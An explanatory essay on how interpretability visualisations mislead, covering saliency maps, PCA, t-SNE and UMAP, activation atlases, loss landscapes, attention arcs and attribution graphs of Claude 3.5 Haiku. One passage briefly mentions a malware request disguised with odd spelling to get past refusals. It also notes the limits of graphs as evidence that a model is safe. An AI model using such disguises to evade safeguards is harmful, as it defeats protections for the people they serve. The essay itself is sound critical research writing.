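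This is probably because contours and heat maps let people discount weak regions. For one map of a polar bear, a participant accepted six of the nine heat maps, apparently ignoring the dim areas around the animal. Another accepted only three of the nine masks, in which the bear's upper and lower body could appear as separate pieces.

People also accepted more versions when the map spilled beyond the object (3.59 on average) than when it covered too little of it (2.41). For the overly large maps, the averages were 4.24 with contours, 3.90 with heat maps and 2.63 with masks. The instructions may have contributed to the preference for larger maps, since two of the three criteria were about whether the map covered the object or its most characteristic parts, and only one was about whether it stayed within the object. If the preference is general, the blur from enlarging a 7-by-7 grid could make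 a map more acceptable to viewers by spreading it over the whole object.

The display range also mattered. People preferred higher cut-offs, which shrink the visible region, for maps that covered too much, and lower ones for maps that covered too little. With heat maps, the lower limit of the colour range had the most influence. Zhao and colleagues built a prototype tool to help designers predict which settings people will accept. A designer could also use it to make an unconvincing map convincing without changing the network.

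These findings concern perceived alignment with an object. The study did not measure faithfulness or ask participants to work out what the network was doing. The researchers made maps for each of the network's five highest-scoring categories, so a map did not always explain the category of the outlined object. A participant could correctly judge that a map fitted a polar bear when it explained the score for a different animal. If a network recognises polar bears by the snow around them, a faithful map would highlight the snow, and participants should reject it for not fitting the bear.

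The results also come from one attribution method and mostly from people with little or no known background in AI. Because the researchers scaled every map to run from 0 to 1, the study cannot show how people would respond to differences in strength between images.

### What a legend can restore

A colour bar with numbers at both ends would distinguish the map that peaks at 0.90 from the one that peaks at 0.009. The numbers are more useful alongside the score difference being explained, because an attribution of 0.90 is most of a difference of 1.2 but a small part of a difference of 30. Integrated gradients attributions add up to the difference between the model's scores for the input and the reference, so a caption can give that difference and name the reference.

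If the software caps values, the legend can state both the cap and the true maximum. In the earlier example, a viewer who saw "Capped at 1, maximum 50" would know to look for a hidden outlier. A display that compares several images can show each one twice, on a shared scale to compare strength and on its own scale to show position.

A legend cannot restore signs removed by taking absolute values or evidence against a category that Grad-CAM has set to zero, and it cannot add detail to a 7-by-7 grid. Drawing the grid's 49 squares without smoothing would at least show viewers how imprecisely the map locates an object's edges.

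## Flattening many dimensions into a map

A heat map shows each attribution at the pixel it belongs to, but activations inside a network have no obvious position on a page. A layer might turn each input into 512 numbers, which a projection has to reduce to two coordinates.

A flat map generally can't preserve all the distances between points in a high-dimensional space. On a page, three points can be equally far from each other if they form a triangle, but no fourth point can be that same distance from all three. In 512 dimensions, 513 points can all be the same distance apart. Drawing four of them as a square makes two of the six distances between them 41% longer than the others. Every projection method therefore distorts some distances to preserve others, and readers need to know which ones it preserves.

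### Principal component analysis

Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the direction in which the data vary most, then the direction at right angles to it with the most remaining variation, and so on. A PCA plot usually shows each input's position along the first two of these *components*. *A Critical Analysis of the Usage of Dimensionality Reduction in Four Domains* (2025) reports that researchers in biology, chemistry, physics and business use simple methods like PCA much more often than the newer t-SNE and UMAP.

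A PCA plot, like a shadow cast straight onto a wall, can shorten the distance between two points but never lengthen it. Dots that are far apart in the plot are therefore at least that far apart in the original space, but dots that overlap may also be far apart there.

Suppose a layer has three independent features with variances of 100, 50 and 1. The first two principal components capture 150/151, or more than 99%, of the variance. But two inputs that differ only in the third feature appear at the same point on the map, and the network may base its decision on that feature, because variance measures how much a feature changes, not how much the next layer depends on it.

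*Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024) describes a small network that had learned an easy feature and a hard one. When only two components of its internal representation were kept, the network still identified the easy feature perfectly, but it needed at least four to identify the hard feature better than chance. A two-dimensional plot of this network would have shown nothing useful about the hard feature.

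The result also depends on which inputs go into the analysis and on whether the activations are rescaled first. Without rescaling, a unit that ranges from 0 to 100 has far more influence on the plot than one that ranges from 0 to 1.

### t-SNE

Van der Maaten and Hinton introduced t-SNE (t-distributed stochastic neighbour embedding) in 2008. It converts the distances between points into probabilities that two points are neighbours, then searches for positions on the page that give similar probabilities. It does not try to preserve the distances themselves.

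Let $x_i$ be the activations for input $i$, and $y_i$ the position of its dot. In the original space, the probability that point $i$ would pick point $j$ as a neighbour is

$$p_{j|i} = \frac{\exp(-\|x_i-x_j\|^2/2\sigma_i^2)}{\sum_{k\neq i}\exp(-\|x_i-x_k\|^2/2\sigma_i^2)}$$

This follows a bell curve of width $\sigma_i$ centred on point $i$. Averaging the two directions and dividing by the number of points $n$ gives one probability per pair, $p_{ij} = (p_{j|i}+p_{i|j})/2n$. On the page, a curve with heavier tails takes the place of the bell curve:

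$$q_{ij} = \frac{(1+\|y_i-y_j\|^2)^{-1}}{\sum_{k\neq l}(1+\|y_k-y_l\|^2)^{-1}}$$

The algorithm starts with the dots in some initial arrangement, often a random one, and moves them little by little to reduce the mismatch

$$C = \sum_{i\neq j} p_{ij}\,\ln\frac{p_{ij}}{q_{ij}}$$

Each term is weighted by $p_{ij}$, so pairs that were close in the original space matter most. If a pair has $p = 0.01$ but is placed far enough apart on the page that $q = 0.001$, its term is 0.01 × ln 10 = 0.023. With the two values swapped, the term is −0.0023. Placing distant points together does raise the sum indirectly, because the $q$ values must add up to 1 and real neighbours then get less, but separating neighbours raises it much more.

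The formula also explains why several natural readings of the plot fail.

The gaps between clusters are a poor guide to distances in the data because the bell curve falls so fast. Its height is about $e^{-50}$ at a distance of 10 widths and $e^{-200}$ at 20. Both are practically zero, so t-SNE has almost no information about which of two remote clusters is farther away. The heavy tails also stretch moderate distances. If we ignore the sums in the denominators, distances of 1 and 3 widths in the data become about 0.8 and 9.4 on the page, so a ratio of 3 becomes a ratio of nearly 12.

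Cluster size and density are unreliable because t-SNE chooses a separate width $\sigma_i$ for every point to match a setting called *perplexity*, roughly the number of close neighbours each point should have. If all the points were ten times farther apart, the widths would be ten times larger and every probability would stay the same. The method therefore tends to expand dense clusters and shrink sparse ones.

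Wattenberg, Viégas and Johnson (2016) demonstrated these effects in *How to Use t-SNE Effectively*, using artificial data with known structure. Two clusters looked about the same size even though one was ten times as spread out. Another test used three clusters of 50 points, with one pair five times as far apart as another. A perplexity of 50 gave a good sense of the layout, while lower values made the clusters look equidistant. When they increased each cluster to 200 points, no perplexity they tried showed the layout well.

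In its best-known example, "How to Use t-SNE Effectively" plots data with no clusters, 500 points drawn at random from a bell-shaped distribution in 100 dimensions. At a perplexity of 2, the plot showed what looked like dramatic clusters. Such a low setting matches each point to only a couple of others, so small accidental groups dominate. A researcher adjusting the perplexity to bring out structure would probably have stopped at this plot.

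At a perplexity of 30, the same data formed an evenly spaced cloud. Wattenberg and colleagues consider this more accurate than any linear projection, and the distances between the points support that view. The average distance between two points is about 14, and roughly 95% of the distances are between 12 and 16. Even spacing shows that the points are all about equally far apart, whereas PCA would crowd many of them into the middle.

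t-SNE can also hide clusters that exist. *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably* (2025) describes work by Yang and colleagues (2021) in which t-SNE failed to show clear clusters in real datasets, even after reasonable tuning. So a t-SNE plot without visible clusters is not good evidence that the data has none.

### UMAP

UMAP (uniform manifold approximation and projection) is a newer method, from 2018, that produces similar-looking plots. It links each point to its nearest neighbours, usually about 15, and gives the link from $i$ to $j$ the weight

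$$w_{j|i} = \exp\left(-\frac{\max(0,\ d_{ij}-\rho_i)}{\sigma_i}\right)$$

where $d_{ij}$ is the distance between them, $\rho_i$ is the distance from $i$ to its nearest neighbour and $\sigma_i$ is again a width chosen for each point. Linked dots then attract each other on the page, and randomly chosen pairs repel.

A point's nearest neighbour always gets a weight of 1, whether it is 0.1 or 50 units away. This removes much of the information about density. The minimum distance setting controls how tightly dots may pack together, so a user can make every cluster look more compact without changing the data.

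*All the single cells* (2024), a guide for biologists, warns that repeated runs of UMAP give different plots, and that the orientation of cell types and the distances between them are meaningless. This is slightly too strong, because starting UMAP or t-SNE from PCA positions instead of random ones can help keep more of the overall layout. But it is still a sensible rule for readers, who can't tell from the plot whether this has worked.

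| Method | What it tries to keep | Main choices | Readings it does not support |
|---|---|---|---|
| PCA | The largest variations across the whole dataset | Which components to show, whether to rescale | That overlapping dots are similar, or that a missing feature is unimportant |
| t-SNE | Each point's close neighbours | Perplexity, number of steps, starting positions | Cluster size, density, width of gaps, position on the page |
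| UMAP | Links between nearest neighbours | Number of neighbours, minimum distance, starting positions | The same as for t-SNE |

### Misuse, and the case for exploring

Researchers often read the plots in these unsupported ways anyway. For *Stop Misusing t-SNE and UMAP for Visual Analytics*, Jeon, Park and colleagues (2025) reviewed 136 papers to measure how common misuse was, and interviewed users and specialists about its causes. They report that misuse has become more common, and that practitioners frequently use the plots to study relationships between clusters even though the plotted distances between clusters are often wrong.

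The 2026 version of Jeon and colleagues' paper opens with a dataset that was already two-dimensional. Both methods separated its clusters well but distorted the distances between points, so a shortage of dimensions can't fully explain the distortion. Two alternatives, densMAP and UMATO, preserved distances and cluster density better on the same data.

People usually defend these plots as a way to form hypotheses. Irizarry (2024), in *Biologists, stop putting UMAP plots in your papers*, still calls UMAP a powerful tool for exploring data. Gamage, Cook and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Lying to Me*, value well-made plots as summaries but warn that different methods and settings can produce very different pictures. This defence is reasonable, but it applies only to people who go on to test what they saw. *A Critical Analysis of the Usage of Dimensionality Reduction in Four Domains* found that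 scientists frequently use projections to confirm ideas as well as to find them. *On UMAP's true loss function* (2021) advises validating any insight from a UMAP plot by experiment.

A first check is to repeat the plot with several settings and random seeds (the numbers that fix the random choices). Wattenberg and colleagues ran t-SNE five times at each setting on points that traced a knotted loop. At a perplexity of 2, two runs produced a circle and the other three introduced breaks that were not in the data. At 50, all five plots looked the same. Stability is only a minimum requirement, because t-SNE evens out cluster sizes in every run and rerunning it would not expose that distortion.

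The next check is a score for how well the plot preserves neighbourhoods. For $n$ points, one simple version is

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{|N_k(x_i)\cap N_k(y_i)|}{k}$$

where $N_k(x_i)$ is the set of the $k$ nearest neighbours of point $i$ in the original space and $N_k(y_i)$ is the same for its dot on the page. If a plot of 1,000 inputs keeps on average four of each point's ten nearest neighbours, it scores 0.4. A random arrangement would score about 0.01, so the plot contains real information, but six of the ten dots nearest to any given one are still wrong.

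A score based on lists of neighbours can be high even when the distances between clusters on the map are misleading. If two well-separated clusters move ten times farther apart on the page, the score stays the same because every point keeps the same neighbours.

Researchers therefore have to check any important claim in the original space. To test whether two groups are far apart, they can compare distances between the groups with distances inside them, using all 512 numbers. They can also run the same projection on random data with similar variances to see how much apparent structure the method produces on its own.

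In *Visualizing Deep Neural Networks with Topographic Activation Maps*, Krug, Ratul and colleagues (2022) arranged a layer's neurons on a page so that neurons with similar activity were close together, then coloured the areas between them by interpolation. With a t-SNE layout, the colour spread into the gaps and enlarged the region around the highly active neurons, so they wrongly appeared to be the majority. The researchers fixed this by spacing the neurons evenly before colouring.

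Krug and colleagues then used the maps to compare how an image network represents photographs of people in seven racial categories. The maps for these categories were easier to tell apart than maps for random groups of photographs. They stress that a system built on the network need not be biased as a result, and suggest using such maps to decide which biases to test for. Their caution seems right, especially because the maps came from an early layer, where differences in colour or lighting might be enough to separate the groups.

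### Activation atlases

A projection shows which inputs are close together but not what they have in common. *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases*, by Carter, Armstrong and colleagues (2019), replaces the projection's dots with pictures. The researchers built atlases of InceptionV1, an image network, in five steps.

1. *Sample.* They ran a million training photographs through the network and recorded the activations at one random position in each, avoiding the edges. Each record is a list of perhaps 512 numbers.
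2. *Project.* They used UMAP to place the million records on a page.
3. *Grid.* They divided the page into square cells.
4. *Average.* They averaged all the activations in each cell.
5. *Draw.* For each average, they generated a synthetic image by optimisation, much as others do for single units. They could also size the images by the number of records in the cell.

The result looks like a map with regions for animal heads, fur, beaches, text and fruit. Each step affects what appears on it.

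Sampling one position per photograph favours whatever covers a lot of space. An object that fills 1% of the positions in a photograph has a 1% chance of being recorded. An atlas also cannot show a response that the sampled images never produced.

Averaging can create combinations of activations that never occurred. Suppose half of the records in a cell have activations of 10 and 0 on two units, and the other half have 0 and 10. Their average is 5 and 5, and the synthetic image will show a blend of two patterns that never appeared together. If the split is 98% to 2%, the average is 9.8 and 0.2, and the rarer pattern almost disappears.

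Carter and colleagues acknowledge that the wrong grid size can hide important features in the averages. A million records give about 2,500 per cell on a 20-by-20 grid, but only about 10 on a 320-by-320 grid. Smaller cells mix fewer patterns, but their averages are noisier.

A designer might reduce the noise by leaving out cells that contain few records. This makes the map cleaner but hides rare responses. With a minimum of 50 records per cell, a pattern that occurs 40 times in a million would disappear if it had a cell to itself, so a blank area does not show that the network has no responses there. On a coarser grid, the pattern would be only a small part of an average over many records.

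The researchers also tried grouping the activations with clustering algorithms, which produce averages that are by definition close to clusters of real activations. They preferred the grid partly because the clustered images were "subjectively worse and less interpretable". This judges the images by how plausible they look, and the less attractive ones may have been more faithful.

Each cell also shows the name of the category it supports most, based on average attributions. In early layers, these averages are very small and the top category is fairly arbitrary, but the cell still shows its name.

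Even so, the atlases gave the researchers hypotheses they could test on the network. In a view comparing "grey whale" with "great white shark", one image on the shark side looked like the red stitching on a baseball. The researchers suspected that the network was using the same detector for stitching and for a shark's teeth and pink mouth. When they pasted a small baseball onto a photograph of a grey whale, the network's answer changed to great white shark.

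They then tested ten patches suggested by atlases, pasting each onto 1,000 images. The patches changed the network's answer to the intended category in about two in five images, and in about half when the researchers could choose the best corner and size. They also compared the patches with random noise, to check that the effect did not come only from covering part of the original object. The evidence that the patches work comes from these tests rather than from the atlases.

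### Training paths that look smooth

Some plots show how a network changes during training. The researcher records all the weights after every step, which gives a path through a space with millions of dimensions, and then uses PCA to draw the path in two. The path often appears as a smooth curve, with most of the variance in the first two components, but this alone does not show that training follows a simple route.

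*PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training* (Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein, 2018) shows that a random walk, in which every step goes in a random direction, gives the same kind of picture. When there are many more dimensions than steps, the steps are almost exactly at right angles to each other. If each step has length 1, the squared distance between two points on the walk is then almost equal to the number of steps between them, by Pythagoras' theorem. All long random walks therefore have nearly the same set of distances, and their PCA plots look nearly the same.

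For a walk of $n$ steps, the position along component $k$ at step $t$ is proportional to

$$\frac{1}{k}\cos\left(\frac{\pi k t}{n}\right)$$

The first coordinate is $x = \cos(\pi t/n)$, and the second is $\tfrac12\cos(2\pi t/n)$, which equals $x^2 - \tfrac12$. The plot of the first two components is therefore a parabola, although the walk is random. Component $k$ accounts for $6/(\pi^2k^2)$ of the variance, which is 61% for the first and 15% for the second. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein confirmed the curves with a simulated walk of 1,000 steps in 10,000 dimensions.

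They also trained ResNet-50, an image network with about 25 million weights. Its path in the middle of training looked almost identical to a random walk, except that the first component had a larger share of the variance, as it would if the walk also drifted steadily in one direction. The network had learned something, since it classified 71% of unseen photographs correctly by the end, but the plot doesn't show whether its route was smooth or noisy. Anyone who publishes such a curve could draw a random walk of the same length beside it and discuss only the differences.

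### Loss surfaces

Another popular picture shows the *loss*, a measure of how wrong the network's outputs are, as a landscape around the trained weights $\theta$. The researcher picks two random directions $\delta$ and $\eta$ and plots

$$f(\alpha,\beta) = L(\theta + \alpha\delta + \beta\eta)$$

Viewers compare the shapes because many researchers have linked wide valleys to networks that do better on new data. But a valley's width can change without any change in the network's behaviour.

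A ReLU, a common kind of unit, turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive numbers unchanged, so multiplying its input by 10 multiplies its output by 10. If someone multiplies one ReLU layer's weights and constants by 10 and divides the next layer's weights by 10, the changes cancel and the network computes the same function.

This example uses a tiny network with output $v \times \max(0, wx)$, an input of 1, a correct answer of 1 and a loss of (output − 1)². Networks A and B below give the same output for every input.

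| Change to the weights | Loss for A ($w=1$, $v=1$) | Loss for B ($w=10$, $v=0.1$) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| Add 0.5 to $w$ | 0.25 | 0.0025 |
| Add 0.5 to $v$ | 0.25 | 25 |
| Increase both by 50% | 1.56 | 1.56 |

Network B looks a hundred times flatter than A in one direction and a hundred times steeper in the other. The last row suggests the remedy, which is to measure steps relative to the size of the weights. Li, Xu and colleagues (2017) proposed this in *Visualizing the Loss Landscape of Neural Nets* under the name *filter normalisation*. A filter is the group of weights that feeds one unit or channel. For filter $j$ in layer $i$, they rescale the random direction $d$ to the length of the actual weights:

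$$d_{ij} \leftarrow \frac{d_{ij}}{\|d_{ij}\|}\,\|\theta_{ij}\|$$

*Cliff Diving* (2022), which applies the method to reinforcement learning, notes that networks with sharper rescaled plots tended to do worse on new data. That is a good reason to prefer rescaled plots to unscaled ones.

The plots still show only two directions out of millions, and *Roughness Index for Loss Landscapes of Neural Network Models* (2021) points out that the result depends on which two are chosen. Random directions can also consistently miss important features. Suppose the loss curves upward with strength 1 in 99% of directions and downward with strength 1 in the remaining 1%. A typical random direction combines all of these and curves upward with a strength of about 0.98. Almost every plot would show a bowl, although the network is not at a minimum.

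### Simplified representations and new data

A projection can also be accurate for the inputs used to make it and wrong for others. Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*. They took the internal representations that determine where a language model directs its attention, kept only the few strongest directions (found by a method closely related to PCA), and ran the model with these reduced representations. If the projection captures what the model does, the reduced model should behave like the original.

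Their main test used sequences of nested brackets such as "([])", with 20 types of bracket and up to 10 levels of nesting. A small model learned to predict which closing bracket comes next. The researchers used 1,000 training sequences to find the strongest directions. With as few as four directions, the reduced model gave nearly the same predictions as the original on bracket patterns from training. On new patterns, the original was still almost perfect, but the reduced model often disagreed with it.

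On more deeply nested sequences, the original model got about 75% of predictions right. A version with eight directions failed on some sequences 11 and 12 levels deep that the original handled correctly. The directions with the most variance captured coarse information, such as whether a bracket was at an odd or even level. That was often enough for familiar sequences, but the model also relied on finer distinctions with less variance.

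The errors can also go the other way. When Friedman and colleagues instead forced the model to attend only to its highest-scoring bracket, this simplified version did slightly better than the original on deep nesting, so someone who studied it would have overestimated the real model.

Larger models trained to complete Java code gave a similar but less uniform result. Simplified versions agreed with the originals less often on JavaScript, PHP and Go than on Java, but deeper nesting in Java code made no noticeable difference. Agreement fell most when a model had to repeat a name from earlier in the code, where simplifying a single attention head lowered it to 75% for Java and to as little as 61% for the other languages.

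All of these models were small, and the researchers simplified only one component at a time. They suggest that including unfamiliar inputs when choosing the directions might narrow some of the gaps. But the chosen directions can still leave out a feature that varies little, even when the sample contains it.

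## Diagrams of information flow inside language models

A projection can show that a network represents two inputs similarly, but not how it gets from an input to an output. Information-flow diagrams are meant to show how the network does this, with lines that stand for influence. A thick line may not matter more than a thin one, and nodes without a line between them may still affect each other, though readers are likely to assume otherwise.

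### Attention arcs

Most language models are *transformers*, which represent each token (a word or word fragment) as a list of numbers, or vector. Attention heads move information between tokens. When a head updates the vector of token $i$, it assigns an *attention weight* $\alpha_{ij}$ to each token $j$ that it can draw on. The weights are positive and add up to 1. A common diagram joins the tokens with arcs, and the thickness of each arc shows its weight.

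Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, point out that the weight is only one of two factors. They write the output of a head as

$$y_i = \sum_j \alpha_{ij}\, f(x_j)$$

where $x_j$ is the vector for token $j$, and $f(x_j)$ is the transformed vector that the head passes on. A weight of 0.8 on a transformed vector of length 0.1 contributes a vector of length 0.08. A weight of 0.2 on a vector of length 2 contributes 0.4. The first token has an arc four times as thick, but the second contributes five times as much.

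Kobayashi and colleagues measured these lengths in BERT on 992 passages from Wikipedia. In an average head, the lengths typically varied by about 22% around their mean, and in the most variable head they ranged from 0.96 to 12.66. Other researchers had found that BERT gives very large attention weights to the marker that separates two passages, although changing those weights hardly affected its predictions. The measurements helped to explain this. For this marker, weight and length had a rank correlation of −0.69, so heads that gave it more weight tended to get less from it. A head's weights must add up to 1 even when no token provides useful information, and the marker seems to be a harmless place to put them. An arc display would therefore draw some of its thickest lines to the marker, even though those weights hardly affect the predictions.

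The lengths also showed that BERT reduces the contribution of common words. Rarer words tended to have longer vectors (a rank correlation of 0.75), but the weights were almost unrelated to rarity (0.06), so arcs drawn from weights alone would not show this effect.

Drawing each arc with a thickness proportional to the length of $\alpha_{ij} f(x_j)$ solves this problem, but the lengths don't show direction. Two contributions of length 0.4 that point in opposite directions cancel out, yet both would have thick arcs. The diagram also shows only one of the 144 heads in the version of BERT in this study.

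Researchers have disagreed about whether attention weights explain a model's output. *Attention is not Explanation* (Jain and Wallace, 2019) found that attention weights often matched gradient-based measures of importance poorly, and that very different attention weights could give nearly the same prediction. *Attention is not not Explanation* (Wiegreffe and Pinter, 2019) replied that a model learns its attention weights together with its other parts, so replacing them afterwards for a single input is not a fair test. Wiegreffe and Pinter instead trained complete models with different attention weights, and found that these weights carried less useful information than the originals. They also argued that an output can have more than one valid explanation.

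Part of this dispute was about what counts as an explanation. The later work on vector lengths suggests that changing the weights can have so little effect partly because the vectors they multiply may be close to zero.

### Building an attribution graph

An *attribution graph* covers much more of the model than an attention display. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes how researchers at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, build one. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applies the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, released in October 2024. In one example, the model completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". The graph shows a path from "Dallas" to "Texas", which combines with a path from "capital" to produce "Austin".

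Besides attention heads, a transformer has layers of ordinary units, many of which respond to several unrelated things. The researchers first replace these layers with a trained substitute called a *cross-layer transcoder*. Its features are rarely active, and each one reads from one layer and can contribute to the output of that layer and all later ones. The substitute for Haiku has 30 million features, of which about 235 are active on a typical token.

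In tests on a smaller, 18-layer model, the largest version of the substitute produced the same most likely next token as the original in 50% of cases, excluding easy cases in which the original was more than 80% confident. To study a particular prompt, the researchers therefore add *error terms*, which make up the difference between the substitute's numbers and the original's. If the original produces 10 and the substitute produces 7, the error term is 3. They also fix the attention weights at the values the original model used for that prompt.

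These corrections guarantee that the substitute gives exactly the same output as the original for that prompt, so the match is not evidence that the two work in the same way.

The next step is to compute the links. The link from feature $s$ to feature $t$ is

$$A_{s\to t} = a_s\, w_{s\to t}$$

where $a_s$ is the activation of $s$, and $w_{s\to t}$ is the strength of its connection to $t$ for this prompt. An activation of 4 and a connection of 0.5 give a link of 2. The links into a feature add up to its total input.

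Even a short prompt can produce millions of links, so the researchers *prune* the graph by removing nodes and links with little influence on the output. They then label the remaining features, mostly by looking at texts that activate them, and group similar ones by hand. In a prompt about the "National Digital Analytics Group", for example, three features were active on "Digital". They respond to the word in different contexts, but the researchers put them in one box because only the word's first letter, D, mattered for the acronym.

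A box that groups features can make the model look simpler than it is. The researchers found many features that promote a particular next word, but none that was active on all 12 prompts they checked that Haiku completes with "during". A box labelled "say 'during'" could therefore contain different features in different diagrams. Ameisen and colleagues tried to automate the grouping but found no method good enough. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) proposes a method to reduce the manual work, but people still derive the final diagram in *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026).

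In the Haiku graphs, Lindsey and colleagues set each node's height by the length of the longest path to it from the prompt, so a reader who took height to mean the layer would be wrong. They also combined the error terms from all layers into one node per token and exempted some nodes of interest from an extra round of pruning.

### How much the graph accounts for

An error term has links to later features but none coming into it, so anyone tracing the output back to the prompt has to stop there. In one case, a user disguised a request for malicious software with odd spelling and capital letters, and Haiku refused. Almost all the nodes on the disguised words were error terms, so the graph could not show what had led to the refusal.

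Ameisen and colleagues use two scores to measure how much of a graph depends on error terms. *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (2026) defines *completeness* as the share of the nodes' inputs that comes from features or prompt tokens instead of error terms, with more weight on nodes with more influence on the output. It defines *replacement* as the share of paths from prompt to output that pass only through features.

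Suppose every node gets 80% of its input from features or tokens and 20% from error terms. The completeness score is then 0.80. If every path has two links, the replacement score is 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, and with four links it falls to 0.41. Replacement is stricter because a path doesn't count toward the score if any part of it goes through an error term.

Ameisen and colleagues report these scores for the prompt "Examiner interviews are available via", which the 18-layer model completes with "telephone". A per-layer transcoder is a simpler substitute whose features contribute only to their own layer.

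| Substitute | Completeness | Replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-layer transcoder | 0.80 | 0.61 |
| Per-layer transcoder | 0.78 | 0.37 |

The large gap in replacement probably comes from the per-layer version's longer paths. For a different prompt, its paths averaged 3.7 links, compared with 2.3 for the cross-layer version.

Both scores describe the corrected substitute. A score of 0.80 means the substitute's features and the prompt tokens account for most of the inputs, but it doesn't mean that 80% of the links exist in the original model.

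### What pruning removes

To decide which nodes to keep, Ameisen and colleagues take the absolute value of every link and rescale the links into each node so that they add up to 1. If $A$ is the table of rescaled links, the influence of each node on every other is

$$B = A + A^2 + A^3 + \cdots$$

where $A$ covers direct links, $A^2$ covers paths with two links, and so on. A path with links of 0.5 and 0.4 contributes 0.2. The researchers rank the nodes by influence on the output and keep the top ones that together account for about 80% of the total. They prune links in a similar way, and describe their thresholds as arbitrary choices that balance important paths against a readable size.

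Pruning can hide many weak paths that matter together. Suppose 61 features link directly to the output. One of them, "Texas", has 40% of the influence, and the other 60 have 1% each. If a designer hides all links below 2%, the diagram shows a single arrow from "Texas". Readers would probably take "Texas" as the main reason for the answer, although the hidden features together have 60% of the influence.

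The 80% rule is safer, because it keeps "Texas" and 40 of the weak features. But it can also remove a group of features that together matter more than a path it keeps. If two features have 62% and 18% of the influence and 20 others have 1% each, the rule keeps only the first two. The discarded features have 20% in total, more than the 18% path that stays in the diagram.

Ameisen and colleagues show the effect of different thresholds on one acronym prompt, counting the pruned nodes as errors.

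| Share of influence kept | Nodes left | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 236 | 0.87 |
| 90% | 137 | 0.83 |
| 80% (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 70% | 27 | 0.58 |

The simplified diagrams in their paper leave out even more. The researchers often omit parts they call "boring", such as features that indicate the prompt is a maths problem, even when the model's output depends on them. They chose not to score these diagrams, so a graph's completeness score does not apply to the simplified diagram beside it.

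With absolute values, a feature can rank highly because it lowers the output score, so a reader needs to see the sign of each link. The rescaling also removes information about strength, much as scaling each heat map separately does. A node with a total input of 100 and one with a total of 0.1 both have rescaled links that add up to 1.

### Attention and inactive features

Links in an attribution graph reflect the content that attention heads move, which attention arcs leave out. But because the attention weights are held fixed when the graph is computed, it does not show why a head attended to one token instead of another.

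Sometimes the main thing to explain is why the model attended to a particular word. Ameisen and colleagues give the example "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", which Haiku completes with "Sally". The graph shows that the earlier "Sally" led to the later one. The model probably attended to the earlier "Sally" because it came after "Aunt", but the graph doesn't show this.

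The same problem affects multiple-choice questions. When Haiku correctly answers "B" to a question about the end of the Second World War, the graph traces the answer to the letter B in the prompt but does not show how the model identified 1945 as the right year. The researchers say this limitation makes some graphs "essentially useless". Newer tools try to fill this gap, including one from OpenMOSS that adds attention tracing and is now listed on Neuronpedia, a website for exploring the insides of language models.

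Graphs normally show only active features, but inactive features can also be important. Haiku has features that represent being unable to answer a question. They are active by default, and familiar names suppress them. Haiku correctly answers a question about Michael Jordan partly because these features are inactive, but the graph does not show them. The researchers found them by comparing prompts about Jordan with prompts about an invented "Michael Batkin". If they had not already suspected that such features were involved, it would have been hard to know which of the millions of inactive features to examine.

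### Published cases

Lindsey and colleagues report that their graphs gave them "satisfying insight" for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They chose their published examples from the successes and call them a biased sample. At that rate, ten successful diagrams would correspond to about 30 prompts without a satisfying explanation.

The failures are unlikely to be random. Ameisen and colleagues focused on cases where attention was not the most interesting part of the computation. A collection of these cases may therefore make language models seem to work through neat chains of concepts more often than they do.

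In one of the best-known examples, the language model Haiku wrote a rhyming couplet whose second line ended in "rabbit". Features for that word were already active at the end of the first line, which is evidence that the model planned the rhyme. But Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. Either the model does not always plan, or the substitute model used to draw the diagrams lacks some of the relevant features.

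Lindsey and colleagues describe their cases as "existence proofs", meaning evidence that a mechanism operates in certain contexts. This is reasonable, since one well-tested example is enough to show that a model can plan a rhyme, though not to estimate how often it does. They say that even in the successful cases, the diagrams show only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms.

Whether an explanation is "satisfying" is also the researchers' judgement, and a satisfying explanation can be unfaithful. It would help to know how often they would also find graphs of a network with random weights satisfying.

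When the success rate is low, a graph with no sign of a problem is only weak evidence that a model is safe. If there is a 50% chance that a model has a dangerous mechanism, and a graph would reveal it a quarter of the time, then a graph that shows no sign of it lowers the chance only to about 43%. Lindsey and colleagues warn that their method could easily miss a mechanism that matters for safety.

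### Testing a graph on the original model

A graph describes the substitute model, so its links are hypotheses about the original model. To test them, researchers change the activation of some features in the original model and check whether later features and the output change as the graph predicts.

In the Dallas example, suppressing the "Dallas" features made Haiku name other state capitals. Replacing the "Texas" features with "California" features made it answer "Sacramento". This is strong evidence for the intermediate step, because the graph predicted a specific new answer unlikely to appear by chance. Lindsey and colleagues also chose their labels and groups before measuring the effects.

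Some confirmed links are weaker evidence. Suppose a graph shows A activating B, B activating C, and C promoting the answer. The researchers' procedure holds the outputs of some layers fixed, which nearly guarantees that suppressing A will reduce B as predicted. Checking whether C and the answer also change is a better test of the graph.

The researchers also have some freedom in setting up the tests. They usually change whole groups of features and often choose the layer that gives the largest effect. To get a clear change in the output, they often have to set features to a negative multiple of their original activation instead of switching them off. In the acronym example, suppressing a feature for an "A" in the second position had only a minor effect at −1 times its original activation, so they used −5 times. Such activations may not occur in normal use. The tests also keep the attention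 weights fixed, so they cannot show effects that depend on changes in attention.

A result that matches an explanation can also be partly luck. For 36 + 59, suppressing the features for a number ending in 6 made Haiku answer 98 instead of 95, as if it had added 9 and 9 in the last digit. By the same reasoning, suppressing the features for 9 should have given 92, as if it had added 6 and 6, but the model answered 91. Ameisen and colleagues report both results and advise caution in interpreting such results.

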